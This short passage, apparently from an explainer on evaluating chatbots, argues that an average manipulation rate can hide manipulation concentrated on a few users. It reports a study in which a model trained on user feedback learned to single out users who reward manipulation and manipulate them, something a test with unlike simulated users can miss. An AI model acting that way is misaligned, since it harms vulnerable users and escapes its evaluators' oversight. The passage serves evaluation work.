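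An average rate also doesn't show how manipulation is distributed across users. A rate of 0.5% could mean that the chatbot manipulates every user in one response out of 200, or that it manipulates 2% of users in a quarter of its responses to them and never manipulates the rest. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback was closer to the second case, since it learned to identify the few users who would reward manipulation. If the assessor's simulated users include nobody like them, she may find no manipulation however many responses she reads.
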